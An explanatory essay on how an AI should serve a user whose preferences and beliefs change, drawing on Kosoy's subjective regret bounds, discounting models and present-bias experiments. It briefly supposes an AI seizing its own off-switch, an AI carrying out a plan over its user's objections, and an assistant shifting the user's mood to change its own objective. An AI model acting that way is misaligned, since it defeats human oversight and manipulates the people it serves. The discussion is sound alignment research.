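# Defining what an AI should optimise for a person whose preferences and beliefs change

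## What it means for preferences and beliefs to be dynamically inconsistent

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people they serve want. Theoretical work usually starts with one AI and one user, and describes the user with a utility function, which scores every outcome by how much the user wants it, and a probability distribution, which represents the user's beliefs about what will happen. Together, these determine which actions the user ought to prefer. This description fits badly when the user's preferences or beliefs change. People lose interest in trips they were eager to take, or come to believe something on Thursday that they doubted on Wednesday, often without learning anything new.

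Economists and game theorists call a person dynamically inconsistent when a plan that is best by their current preferences and beliefs is no longer best by their later ones, even though they have learned nothing unforeseen in between. Economists also call this "time inconsistency", and they describe the person at each moment as a separate "self" whose wishes the other selves may not share.

### A decision in two steps

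Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to plan her Saturday. The assistant has until Thursday night to buy her a non-refundable museum ticket. If it doesn't buy the ticket, it waits for Friday's weather forecast and then books either a trip to the coast or a seat at the cinema.

A reward is a number that measures how much Ana likes what happens. Suppose her reward is 5 for the museum, 4 for the cinema, and 10 for the coast in sun but 0 in rain. She believes that Friday's forecast is reliable and has a one-half chance of predicting sun. A history is the sequence of the AI's actions and observations so far, such as "held off, then saw a forecast of rain". A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history, so it must include an action for each forecast, even though only one will arrive.

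The value function gives the expected total reward from a history onward if the AI follows a given policy. The easiest way to find the best policy is to start from the end. After a forecast of sun the coast is best, with a value of 10; after a forecast of rain the cinema is best, with a value of 4. Holding off is therefore worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, against 5 for the ticket, and the best policy holds off. This is a small case of the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

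$$V(h) = \max_a \Big[\, r(h,a) + \sum_o P(o \mid h,a)\, V(hao) \Big]$$

Here $r(h,a)$ is the immediate reward of action $a$ after history $h$, $P$ is the probability of each observation $o$, and $hao$ is the history with that action and observation added. The value of a history is the reward of the best next action plus the average value of the histories that action may lead to. In long-horizon problems, the second term is usually multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1.

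The same quantities measure how much value one wrong step loses. The Bellman error of an action, relative to a reference policy, is the value of following that policy from a given history minus the value of first taking the action and then following the policy. If the reference is the best policy, buying the ticket on Wednesday has a Bellman error of 7 − 5 = 2. With a poorer reference policy, the error can be negative, since the action may be an improvement. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematics of learning agents, uses this quantity as the basis of her proposal for users whose preferences and beliefs change.

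In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, "Bellman error" often means the amount by which an *estimated* value function fails to satisfy the Bellman equation. A program that estimated the value of Ana's opening position at 9, and the two later values correctly at 10 and 4, would have an error of 2 at the opening position, but it might still take every right action. An error in Kosoy's sense, by contrast, belongs to an action and remains even when every value is known exactly.

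So far Ana is dynamically consistent. If the forecast is rain she will want the cinema on Friday, and Wednesday's policy already included that. This is ordinary learning: the evidence arrived and the plan had a branch for it. Now let the forecast be sun, and let Ana find on Friday that she dreads the drive and rates the coast at only 3. Wednesday's plan leads to the coast and Friday's self prefers the cinema, although sun was one of the two forecasts for which she had planned. That is dynamic inconsistency. (News of a closed coast road, if she had never considered the possibility, would upset the plan too, but the fault would lie in a gap in the plan.)

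### How discounting can reverse a preference

The best-studied source of inconsistency is the way people weigh delay. A discount function multiplies a reward by a weight that shrinks as the delay grows. Under exponential discounting, a reward $t$ weeks away has the weight $\delta^t$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. To choose between a reward $x$ in $t$ weeks and a larger reward $y$ one week later, the person compares $\delta^t x$ with $\delta^{t+1} y$. The factor $\delta^t$ cancels, leaving $x$ against $\delta y$, so the ranking does not depend on $t$.

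Under hyperbolic discounting, in its simplest form, the weight is $1/(1+t)$. Nothing cancels. The sooner reward has twice the weight of the later one when it is available at once, but only 7/6 of its weight when it is five weeks off. Take a reward of 10 and a reward of 15 one week later, and set $\delta$ at one half so that both functions treat the first week alike:

| Weeks until the smaller reward | Exponential: 10 sooner | Exponential: 15 later | Hyperbolic: 10 sooner | Hyperbolic: 15 later |
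|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 1.67 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0 | 10.00 | 7.50 | 10.00 | 7.50 |

The exponential discounter prefers the 10 at every distance, always valuing it at four-thirds of the 15. She is very impatient, but she never departs from a plan. (With $\delta$ at 0.9, she would prefer the 15 at every distance.) The hyperbolic discounter at first plans to wait for the 15, is indifferent one week before the 10 is available, and takes the 10 once she can have it immediately. The only change between her plan and her choice is that five weeks passed, as she knew they would.

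The economist Robert Strotz gave the first formal treatment of dynamic inconsistency in the mid-1950s, in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. He showed that if the weight of a reward depends only on its delay, only exponential discounting ensures that the best plan remains best as time passes. He argued that a person who foresees that their preferences will reverse can either bind their later self in advance or choose only among plans their later self will carry out. The second strategy leads to the game among selves that Kosoy uses.

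There is good evidence that people are less impatient about rewards that are further in the future. Richard Thaler reported in 1981 that subjects were indifferent between 15 dollars now and 30 after three months, 60 after a year or 100 after three years, which implies annual discount rates of 277, 139 and 63 per cent. George Ainslie found that a substantial number of people would take 50 dollars now over 100 in six months, but would not take 50 in three months over 100 in nine. In an experiment by Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999), most subjects who chose a free film to watch immediately picked a lowbrow one, but more than 70 per cent of the films picked four or more days ahead were highbrow.

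The hyperbolic curve is a further inference. When a subject answers questions about different delays in one sitting, her answers show a reversal over time only if she will discount in three months as she does today. Daniel Read has offered a rival account, in which people discount a delay more heavily when it is divided into shorter intervals. This would produce the same falling impatience without any reversal. Subjects also vary widely, and many people learn to choose consistently in most situations. The curve is therefore a useful model of one way preferences can change, but a designer has no grounds to assume that a particular user follows it.

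### Beliefs that move without evidence

Plans depend on beliefs as much as on preferences, and beliefs can be inconsistent in the same way. The standard of consistency here is Bayesian updating, in which a person who observes something replaces each probability by the probability conditional on that observation. Before the observation arrives, the expected utility of a plan is a weighted sum over the possible observations:

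$$E_\mu[U \mid \pi] = \sum_o \mu(o)\, E_{\mu \mid o}[U \mid \pi]$$

where $\mu$ is the person's belief, $U$ the utility function, $\pi$ the plan, and $\mu \mid o$ the belief after observing $o$. (The formula takes the case in which the plan acts only after the observation.) What the plan does after one observation has no effect on the terms for the others. The best plan must therefore be best within each branch that has positive probability, because otherwise a swap within that branch would have raised the total. And a later self who has updated by Bayes' rule, with the same utilities, ranks her remaining options by exactly the term for her branch. She has no reason to deviate.

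It also follows that a Bayesian's belief today equals the average of the beliefs she expects to hold tomorrow. Suppose the weather service will publish a preliminary outlook on Thursday that is equally likely to raise Ana's probability of a sunny forecast to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1. The average is still 0.5. After a bad outlook, holding off is worth only 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the assistant should buy the museum ticket for 5, and Ana would already agree with that on Wednesday. With this possible purchase included, her plan is worth ½ × 9.4 + ½ × 5 = 7.2, a little more than the 7 it was worth without the outlook.

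Now suppose there is no outlook, and Ana simply wakes up on Thursday with a probability of 0.1. The ticket is again the better choice by that belief, 5 against 4.6. But Wednesday's plan never had the assistant buy a ticket without news, and by Wednesday's belief buying one is worse by 2. Ana holds the same belief on Thursday in both cases and gives the same instruction. The cases differ only in how she reached that belief, so an assistant that sees only the instruction cannot tell which case it is in.

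Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that a perfect Bayesian can have a hyperbolic discount curve. Suppose a promised reward may vanish, at a constant rate. If the person knows the rate, the chance that the reward is still there falls exponentially. If she doesn't know it, and her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance after $t$ weeks is $1/(1+t)$. Today she ranks the 10 and the 15 as the hyperbolic discounter in the table does. But if both are still on offer after five weeks, she has learned that the risk is probably low. The chance that the reward survives one more week is then 6/7 rather than the initial 1/2, so the 15 is worth 12.9 to her and she waits for it, whereas a hyperbolic discounter who restarts her curve at that point takes the 10.

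### The usual criterion of alignment, and what it presupposes

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the whole preference-based approach, describes the usual goal for an AI serving a single person as satisfying that person's preferences as fully as possible. This goal doesn't specify whose beliefs should determine which action will satisfy them. Kosoy proposes that the AI should maximise the user's expected utility, calculated using the user's own beliefs. In the notation above, it should choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises $E_\mu[U \mid \pi]$, where both $U$ and $\mu$ are the user's.

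The forum essay *Policy Alignment* argues for using the user's beliefs. In its example, an AI has learned the user's utility function perfectly but predicts consequences using its own beliefs. The AI rates a plan as very likely to turn out well, the user rates it as very likely to turn out badly, and there is no time to test who is right. The AI will carry out the plan over the user's objections, whereas it would not if it chose the action with the highest expected utility according to the user's beliefs.

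A commenter on the essay objected that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, whatever its user would have thought. The reply was that a user who trusts the AI about lottery numbers will approve of a policy of buying in such cases, and a user who doesn't trust it has no reason to want the purchase. That seems right, but it depends heavily on what the user believes about the AI, and that belief can change like any other.

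An AI does not start out knowing its user's utilities and beliefs, so Kosoy states the criterion as a requirement on learning, which she calls a subjective regret bound. Regret is how far an AI falls short of a reference policy. That policy usually knows the true environment, but in the subjective definition it knows only what the user knows. The AI's performance must approach the reference policy's as the planning horizon grows, that is, as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If Ana's assistant wrongly buys the museum ticket on the first weekend, it loses 2 by her beliefs. If it learns from this and makes no more mistakes, the average loss over a hundred such weekends is 0.02.

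The two kinds of regret can differ for the same action. Suppose the forecast turns out to be rain. A policy given this forecast in advance would have bought the museum ticket and earned 5, whereas the assistant that held off ends up at the cinema with 4. Its ordinary regret is therefore 1, but its subjective regret is 0 because holding off was correct given everything Ana knew on Wednesday.

The subjective version matters most where mistakes are permanent. Kosoy gives the standard example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme. In one possible world, action A leads irreversibly to a bad state and action B to a good one, and in another the outcomes are swapped. No learner can guarantee low ordinary regret in both, because it can only find out which world it is in by trying an action. The subjective version only requires the AI to do as well as a reference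 policy limited to the user's knowledge, which faces the same uncertainty.

Kosoy wants to use such a bound to rule out dangerous behaviour indirectly. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* explains the strategy with the example of an AI that seizes control of its own off-switch. Such an AI would score badly on a well-chosen objective, so a proof that an AI scores well would show that it doesn't seize the switch. The essay expresses scepticism about such indirect arguments. They are also only as good as the objective, which contains a single $U$ and a single $\mu$.

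Bayesian updating causes no problem here, because every later belief is the original $\mu$ conditioned on evidence. The unexplained change in Ana's belief on Thursday does cause one. Under her Wednesday belief, buying the ticket has a regret of 2 and holding off has none. Under her Thursday belief, holding off has a regret of 0.4 and buying has none. No action has zero regret under both, and the formula doesn't specify which belief to use. An assistant that keeps using the Wednesday belief overrides what Ana now says, on grounds she no longer accepts. An assistant that always uses her latest belief gives her earlier plans no weight, and if it can influence her mood, it can change the objective it is optimising.

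In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy still defends applying expected utility to humans. She calls the objection that humans have no utility function "deeply unconvincing", and rests her case more on the large body of successful theory built on expected utility than on the theorems that derive it from axioms.

She addressed the problem of changing users in Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, her design for an AI that learns a person's knowledge and values by asking questions in a formal language, each with an explanation in plain words. To assume little about the user's competence, she allowed for users who decline to answer, contradict themselves, or are "fickle" and change their answers. Her first remedy for fickleness was to trust later answers over earlier ones and have the AI ask for a committed answer shortly before any irreversible step. In a later forum comment, she considered users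 who change their minds in ways that Bayesian updating need not describe, which leaves the subjective regret bound without a well-defined prior. She informally sketched a proposal to treat the person after each history as a separate player in a game and add up the Bellman errors of the players who actually occur, each by that player's own preferences and beliefs. She argues that this makes the separate commitment step unnecessary, because the user's current beliefs about how good their later beliefs will be already determine whether the AI should wait.

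## Finding out what kind of change a person shows

If Ana gives up the sunny coast for the cinema on Friday, what her assistant should do depends on why she switched. If she slept badly, it could wait until the afternoon and ask again. If she has heard that the coast road is jammed, it should change the booking. If she has stopped enjoying the sea, it should change the booking and drop the coast from future plans. If she tapped the wrong button, it should keep to the plan. Her one choice fits all of these explanations, so the assistant needs more observations.

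| Kind of change | How it would explain Ana's reversal | Observation that would tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | The drive is close, and the pleasure of the beach comes after it | She still picks the coast for a Saturday some weeks away, but reverses again whenever the drive is near |
| Passing bodily or emotional state | She is tired | While tired she also turns down the coast for later dates; once rested she wants it again |
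| New information | She has heard about heavy traffic | She can name the news, and would have planned differently on Wednesday had she known it |
| Lasting change of taste | She no longer likes the sea | The new choice holds for months, whatever her mood, for near and distant dates alike |
| Non-Bayesian belief revision | She has come to distrust the forecast for no reason | Her stated probabilities move without evidence, while her ratings of the outcomes stay put |
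| Noise | She answered carelessly | Her answers flip as often within ten minutes as across a week, and in both directions |
| Outside influence | A cinema advertisement worked on her | Similar people who, by chance, did not see the advertisement do not change |

Several of these kinds of change can happen at once. Outside influence always works through one of the others, since an advertisement may inform Ana, change her tastes or put her in the mood for a film. Detecting outside influence therefore requires a comparison group of people who weren't exposed to it, which is harder to arrange when the influence comes from the assistant itself.

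### Present bias in work and in money

Economists usually measure present bias with a simpler formula than the hyperbolic curve. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting keeps the exponential weights and adds one number, $\beta$, which scales down everything that is not immediate:

$$U = u_0 + \beta\,(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \dots)$$

This is ordinary exponential discounting if $\beta$ is 1, and the person is present-biased if $\beta$ is below 1. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) illustrates the formula with two options. The virtuous one yields 25 units of utility in the first period and 200 in the second, and the tempting one yields 100 in each. With $\beta$ at one half and $\delta$ at 1, a person choosing when the first period has arrived values the virtuous option at 25 + ½ × 200 = 125 and the tempting one at 150. When both are still a period away, the values are 112.5 and 100,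 so she plans to choose the virtuous option but switches to the tempting one when the time comes.

Most early experiments offered people money on different dates, which is a poor way to find $\beta$. A subject who prefers cash today may simply distrust the experimenter's promise to pay later. She can also borrow or save outside the laboratory, so she need not spend the money on the date she receives it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided both problems by having subjects schedule tedious work. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks and promised 100 dollars in the last week to everyone who completed all the work. The tasks were transcribing rows of blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, and each took just under a minute.

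In week 1, subjects chose how to divide tasks between weeks 2 and 3, at five rates of exchange between the two weeks' work. In week 2, they divided the tasks again at the same rates without seeing their earlier answers, and the experimenters randomly chose one of the two weeks' decisions for subjects to carry out. Each week, subjects had to do ten tasks of each type before making any decisions, so they knew how dull the work was.

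The 80 subjects in the main analysis had assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when planning. When week 2 arrived they assigned it 24.1, about 9 per cent fewer. To turn this into an estimate of $\beta$, Augenblick and colleagues assumed that subjects minimise a total cost of effort

$$(e_1 + 10)^c + \beta\,\delta^7 (e_2 + 10)^c$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the sooner and later tasks, the 10 stands for the compulsory work, $c$ measures how steeply the work becomes more burdensome, and $\beta$ counts only if the sooner date is today. The different rates of exchange identify $c$. The gap between the plan and the later decision then identifies $\beta$, which came out at 0.89 with a standard error of 0.03. Together with their estimate of 1.59 for $c$, this implies that a person who would have split 50 tasks evenly a week ahead does 21 or 22 of them on the day.

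The same subjects also divided money between dates, with immediate payments made in cash. The estimated $\beta$ for money was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which delays were included, and the higher estimate was not statistically distinguishable from 1. A subject's present bias for money had almost no correlation with her present bias for work. This evidence suggests that an assistant that learned how Ana handles her savings would learn little about how she handles chores.

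Augenblick and colleagues considered four other possible causes of a reversal in the schedule. Lack of time was unlikely, since subjects had about eight hours left on average when they made their second decision. If subjects had found the work harder than expected, the estimated cost curve should have changed between the weeks in a way that explained the shift, but it did not. Uncertainty about how busy they would be could also make plans and choices differ, but in simulations it mostly raised the estimate of $\beta$, which would hide present bias. To check for error, they repeated the procedure in weeks 4 and 5. Subjects who had postponed work the first time did so again on the matching decision about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for other decisions. The tendency is real but far from a fixed trait, and the sizes of a subject's shifts in the two rounds were not significantly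 correlated.

Their best evidence is that some subjects wanted to bind themselves. In week 4 subjects could choose whether the lottery would favour their early plan or their later decision. When the choice was free, 59 per cent favoured the early plan. They had an estimated $\beta$ of 0.84 from the first round, compared with 0.97 for the rest. Someone who had merely been careless, or who expected to learn something useful in the meantime, would have no reason to commit to the early plan. But 91 per cent preferred flexibility once commitment cost 25 cents. This may weaken the evidence less than it seems to, because the average shift of 2.5 tasks amounted to about two minutes of work.

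Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of the present-bias parameter from 28 articles on experiments of this type, in which subjects divide a budget between two dates. About 77 per cent of the estimates were below 1, which indicates present bias. The precision-weighted average was 0.99, and a model that allowed for differences between studies gave 0.95. In the nine studies that had subjects divide effort, the corresponding figures were 0.91 and 0.88.

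Researchers may also publish more readily when they find present bias. Imai and colleagues saw signs of this, most clearly in the effort studies, where the less precise estimates were more extreme. Two correction methods gave a $\beta$ for effort of 0.90 and 0.93. A third, which extrapolates to a hypothetical study with no sampling error, gave 0.99, with no significant present bias.

*A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and found larger effects. Its corrected estimate for money is 0.94 (95 per cent interval 0.91 to 0.97). For other rewards, the estimate is 0.75 (0.64 to 0.86), with no sign of selective reporting. It is therefore fairly certain that people show present bias for things they consume or do, but the estimated size of the bias depends a good deal on which studies one includes and how one corrects them.

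The result also depends on who takes part. In an earlier experiment with 697 low-income Chinese high school students, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for money as well as food. Students took 4.2 per cent more food and 7 per cent more money on the sooner date when that date was the day they made the decision. Cheung and colleagues suggest that the better-off participants in other studies may have had few self-control problems.

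Present bias also seems to depend on how likely a choice is to take effect. Reddinger (2025) compared work schedules people chose two days ahead with those they chose when the work was imminent, and found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to take effect. In the Berkeley experiment, any single decision had less than a one-in-ten chance of counting, so the experiment may have understated the present bias people show when they face a real chore.

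A person can also break her plans because she made them on false assumptions. The economist Matthew Gibson and his co-authors compared present bias with over-optimism, in which someone schedules too much work because she expects it to be easier to fit in than it is. Information about her own past choices can distinguish the two. An optimist who sees that she postponed work three weeks in a row has a reason to plan less, whereas a present-biased person whose expectations were accurate learns nothing new. The results ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and were consistent with optimism. Optimism may also explain why few people take up commitments, since an optimist sees no need for them.

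Such mistakes about oneself can be expensive. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier analysed the attendance of 7,752 members of three American health clubs in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006). Members on a monthly contract costing over 70 dollars went about 4.3 times a month and paid more than 17 dollars a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost 10 dollars a visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier consider overconfidence about future self-control, or about future efficiency, the most plausible explanation. Attendance records alone don't show which. An assistant could find out by asking members how often they expected to go when they signed up, and then how often they wished they had gone.

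### Hunger and other passing states

Present bias changes only choices about the present. A strong bodily state can also distort choices about a time when the state will have passed, so an experimenter can tell the two effects apart. Read and van Leeuwen offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam, who did not know they were in an experiment. Each employee chose from apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and chocolate bars for delivery a week later, and had an unexpected chance to change the choice when the snack arrived.

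The timing created four groups of 50. People chose either straight after lunch, when most had eaten enough, or late in the afternoon, when most were hungry, and the delivery a week later also came at one of these two times. If people predicted their future appetites perfectly, their hunger at the moment of the first choice would make no difference. It did make a difference, and employees who chose while hungry asked for more unhealthy snacks. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, who used this experiment in their 2003 paper on projection bias, give the share of unhealthy choices made in advance:

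| | Snack to arrive when hungry | Snack to arrive after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

People took the future into account, since the shares in the left column are 30 to 36 points higher than those in the right. But being hungry while choosing added another 16 to 22 points, even though that hunger would have passed long before the snack arrived. Read and van Leeuwen call this failure to imagine oneself in another state an intrapersonal empathy gap.

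When the snacks arrived, employees switched towards the unhealthy ones. A difference in hunger cannot easily explain the switch in the groups that chose at the same time of day on both occasions, so their switch looks like present bias. The experiment has weaknesses, since time of day was only a stand-in for hunger and the choice for immediate eating always came second. Still, an assistant could apply the same logic with little effort. If Ana cancels her plans for this weekend and her plans for next month at the same time, a mood is a likelier cause than present bias, and it makes sense to ask her again the next day.

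### Beliefs that move too much

Ana's beliefs could have changed without her preferences changing. The assistant could find this out by asking for her probabilities separately from her ratings of the outcomes, but it still wouldn't know whether the new belief was a reasonable response to something she had learned. It usually can't observe everything she has seen or heard. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), devised a test that needs only the sequence of probabilities a person states.

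Let $p$ be a person's probability for a yes-or-no event and $p'$ her probability at the next date. Her uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at one half and zero when she is sure either way. Her movement is the squared change $(p'-p)^2$. Because a Bayesian's belief is the average of those she may hold next,

$$E\big[(p'-p)^2\big] = E[p'^2] - p^2 = p(1-p) - E\big[p'(1-p')\big]$$

Ana's expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. When Thursday's outlook moves her from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, the movement is 0.4² = 0.16 either way, and her uncertainty also falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. Friday's forecast removes the remaining uncertainty and adds 0.09 to both totals on average. Suppose instead that she moves from 0.5 to 0.1 overnight without having seen any outlook, drifts back to 0.5 by the evening, and then sees the forecast. She has moved by 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.25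 = 0.57, but her uncertainty has fallen by only 0.25.

The equation holds only on average, so a single sequence of predictions proves little. A perfect Bayesian who gets a favourable outlook and then a forecast of rain goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0, a movement of 0.97. The assistant would therefore need many of Ana's predictions on many subjects. The test also assumes that her starting probabilities are about right on average, since a person with badly mistaken initial beliefs can fail it while updating correctly. If these conditions hold and her beliefs still move too much, she is reacting to things that carry little information. If they move too little, she is probably neglecting evidence.

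Stated beliefs can also shift with the order of the questions. In 1997 Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, naming Clinton first to half of them and Gore first to the other half. David Moore reported in a 2002 study of question order that 50 per cent called Clinton honest when he came first and 57 per cent when he came after Gore. Gore got 68 per cent when he came first and 60 per cent when he came after Clinton. The gap between them was 18 points when each man came first and 3 points when each came second, although a question about one gives no new information about the other. The two halves were different people, so the poll doesn't show that any individual changed her mind. But a designer who compares a person's answers over time has to keep the question order fixed or vary it at random, because a change in order may otherwise change the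 answers.

### Repeated moral judgements

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) make the most direct attempt to separate real change from noise in the context of AI alignment. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each description listed eight features of the patient, including number of dependent children, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and participants could complete up to five sessions, about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five.

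Six comparisons were repeated twice in every session. In two of them, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. Two were more balanced, and in the last two, four features favoured each patient. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, least often on the lopsided pairs.

The measure treats the answer a participant gave more often as her usual one, so someone who tossed a coin all ten times would score about 38 per cent on average, not 50. A rate of 20 per cent is therefore roughly halfway between perfect consistency and guessing. Some of the flips may also be effects of order, because the order of the features, and of the patients on the screen, changed at random each time to stop participants from recognising the pair.

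Answers also changed more often when the two patients were close to a tie by the participant's own standards, when she used more of the features, and when she took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise. The link with close ties doesn't support this, however, because a person with completely fixed preferences and some noise in her choices would show it too. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Keswani and colleagues themselves use to measure difficulty, the probability of choosing patient A is

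$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two patients' weighted scores. A difference of 2.75 gives the less favoured answer 6 per cent of the time, and a difference of 1.39 gives it 20 per cent of the time. The whole observed range can come from one unchanging set of weights.

Evidence of real change has to come from how choices differ over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each participant's choices in each session. The model is a formula that weighs the eight features to predict a choice. They then compared the predictions of models from different sessions on 10,000 random pairs and measured how often they agreed, beyond what chance would produce. If two models agree on 80 per cent of pairs and chance alone would give 50, their score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. Noise that stays constant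 can't explain this decline, so some participants' ways of deciding probably did drift. However, the correlation between agreement and time was only −0.12, over about eight days.

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median of each measure:

| Group | Participants | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable models | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer as time went on |
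| Stable answers, unstable models | 49 | Began with more features and also narrowed them down |
| Unstable answers, stable models | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable answers, unstable models | 153 | Kept using many features but shifted their importance |

Most people fell into one of the two matching groups, because the measures correlate at 0.65. Noise alone would produce such a correlation. A model fitted to 60 erratic answers will differ from the next model even if the person's values stay the same, so the models' instability partly reflects noisy answers.

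To see how much this reduces an AI's accuracy, they trained three kinds of predictor. Two were small neural networks that learned from one participant at a time. The third was GPT-2, an early language model, which they fine-tuned on half of everyone's answers pooled together. All three did worst on the participants with unstable answers and unstable models. Compared with the most stable group, the error rate for these participants was 16 percentage points higher with one of the individual networks and 5 points higher with GPT-2, which was less accurate for every group. Better predictors could close only part of this gap, because if a person gives her less usual answer a fifth of the time at random, even a perfect model of her values will be wrong that often.

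Keswani and colleagues also trained a network on a single session and tested it on the sessions that followed. For the least stable group, errors increased significantly with the number of comparisons since training in three of the four tests, and the increase narrowly missed significance in the other. In a regression on the networks trained in the first session, this group's error rate starts at about 24 per cent, against 14 per cent for the most stable participants, and rises by about 7 percentage points over the four later sessions. This is better evidence of drift, since constant noise would keep the error rate level. But it is weaker than it looks, because the researchers had put people in this group for having models that changed between sessions.

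None of this shows why anyone changed. Participants who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI should follow their later answers. Or they may have tired of reading eight lines about each patient, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide. Participants who kept using many features may have unsettled views, or may think each case deserves to be judged on its own. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that records of choices aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and they call for data on people's reasons.

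The study's questionnaire gives slight evidence that fatigue, rather than reflection, simplified people's choices. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The stable groups, whose choices drew on the fewest features, reported using more than the models detected, whereas someone who had thought it through and settled on two features would presumably have reported only those two. But the difference between the groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in words. A better test would be to give some participants a long rest before the final session and others a reason to reflect, such as writing a defence of their choices. If tiredness caused the simplification, the rested group should return to using more features.

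### Error or preference

In her defence of expected utility, Kosoy objects to reading too much into findings like these. She argues that much of the irrationality people display comes from error or limited computation, and so is not evidence that they have irrational preferences. For example, a chess player can blunder while still wanting to win.

The kidney study fits her view well, because fixed weights with some noise account for most of what participants did and leave only a modest drift unexplained. The hunger experiment fits it for a different reason. An employee who orders crisps for a time when she won't be hungry has misjudged what she will want, but her preference for the right snack at the right time may never have changed.

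The effort experiment is harder to explain as error. Random mistakes should move work towards the present as often as away from it. Individual estimates showed that 56 per cent of the Berkeley subjects were biased towards the present and 29 per cent the other way. If noise is equally likely to produce either result, it could account for about half of the apparent present bias, and the rest needs another cause. Limited computation can cause systematic errors, as it does in Gibson's optimists, but a subject who chose to favour her early plan seems to have known how she would act later.

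Kosoy could reply that such a subject has disowned her later choice, so the later choice is the mistake and the plan is her preference. The data are consistent with this reading but don't establish it, because 41 per cent of subjects favoured the later decision when commitment was free, and nearly everyone did when it cost 25 cents. A designer who counts the later choice as an error must already have decided that the earlier self is the one who knows what she wants.

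## Modelling a changing person as a series of decision-makers

A designer can model a changing person before deciding which self is right. In the usual model, each self is a player in a game who makes one choice and judges everything that follows by her own preferences. She cannot choose for a later self unless she finds a way to bind that self, so what she should do depends on what she expects the later selves to do.

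### Three ways to plan a gym membership

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym example, restated here in months rather than the paper's steps. Suppose Ana can buy a membership in January for a reward of −1, or go home for 0. If she buys it, in February she can exercise for a reward of −16, or go home for 0. If she exercises, she gets a reward of 30 in March. She discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward $t$ months away the weight $1/(1+t)$.

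In January, the whole plan is worth

$$-1 - \tfrac{16}{2} + \tfrac{30}{3} = +1$$

but by February the rest of it is worth

$$-16 + \tfrac{30}{2} = -1$$

so January's self wants to buy the membership and exercise, and February's self wants to go home.

A naive planner chooses the best plan by her present preferences, takes its first step and assumes that her later selves will carry out the rest. Ana buys the membership because the full plan is worth +1. In February she plans again and finds that going home is better, so the money she spent on the membership is wasted.

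A committed planner (Skalse and Abate say "resolute") chooses the best plan at the start and keeps to it. Ana buys the membership and exercises, although by February she would rather not.

A sophisticated planner predicts what her later selves will do and chooses the best action given that prediction. January's self predicts that February's self will go home. Buying is therefore worth −1 to her, not +1, so she never buys. This is the equilibrium policy, because no self could do better by changing her own action alone.

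| Plan | January | February | Worth to January's self | Worth to February's self, from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys | Goes home | −1 | 0 |
| Committed | Buys | Exercises | +1 | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | Has no membership to use | 0 | 0 |

Skalse and Abate prove that the three ways of planning coincide under exponential discounting, and that each is then optimal. They differ only when preferences can reverse.

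Resolve alone is not enough for commitment, because January's self needs a way to influence what February's self does. Suppose the gym accepts a deposit of $b$ in January and returns it if Ana exercises. Exercising is then worth $b - 1$ to February's self, so she goes if $b$ is above 1. January's self pays $b$ and values its return at $b/2$, which makes the plan worth $1 - b/2$ to her. With a deposit of 1.2 she gets 0.4. This is less than the 1 she would get if she could commit without a deposit, but more than the 0 she gets by staying at home, so a sophisticated planner would pay it. An AI that manages Ana's bookings could have the same effect by refusing to cancel, though whether it should depends on whose preferences ought to count.

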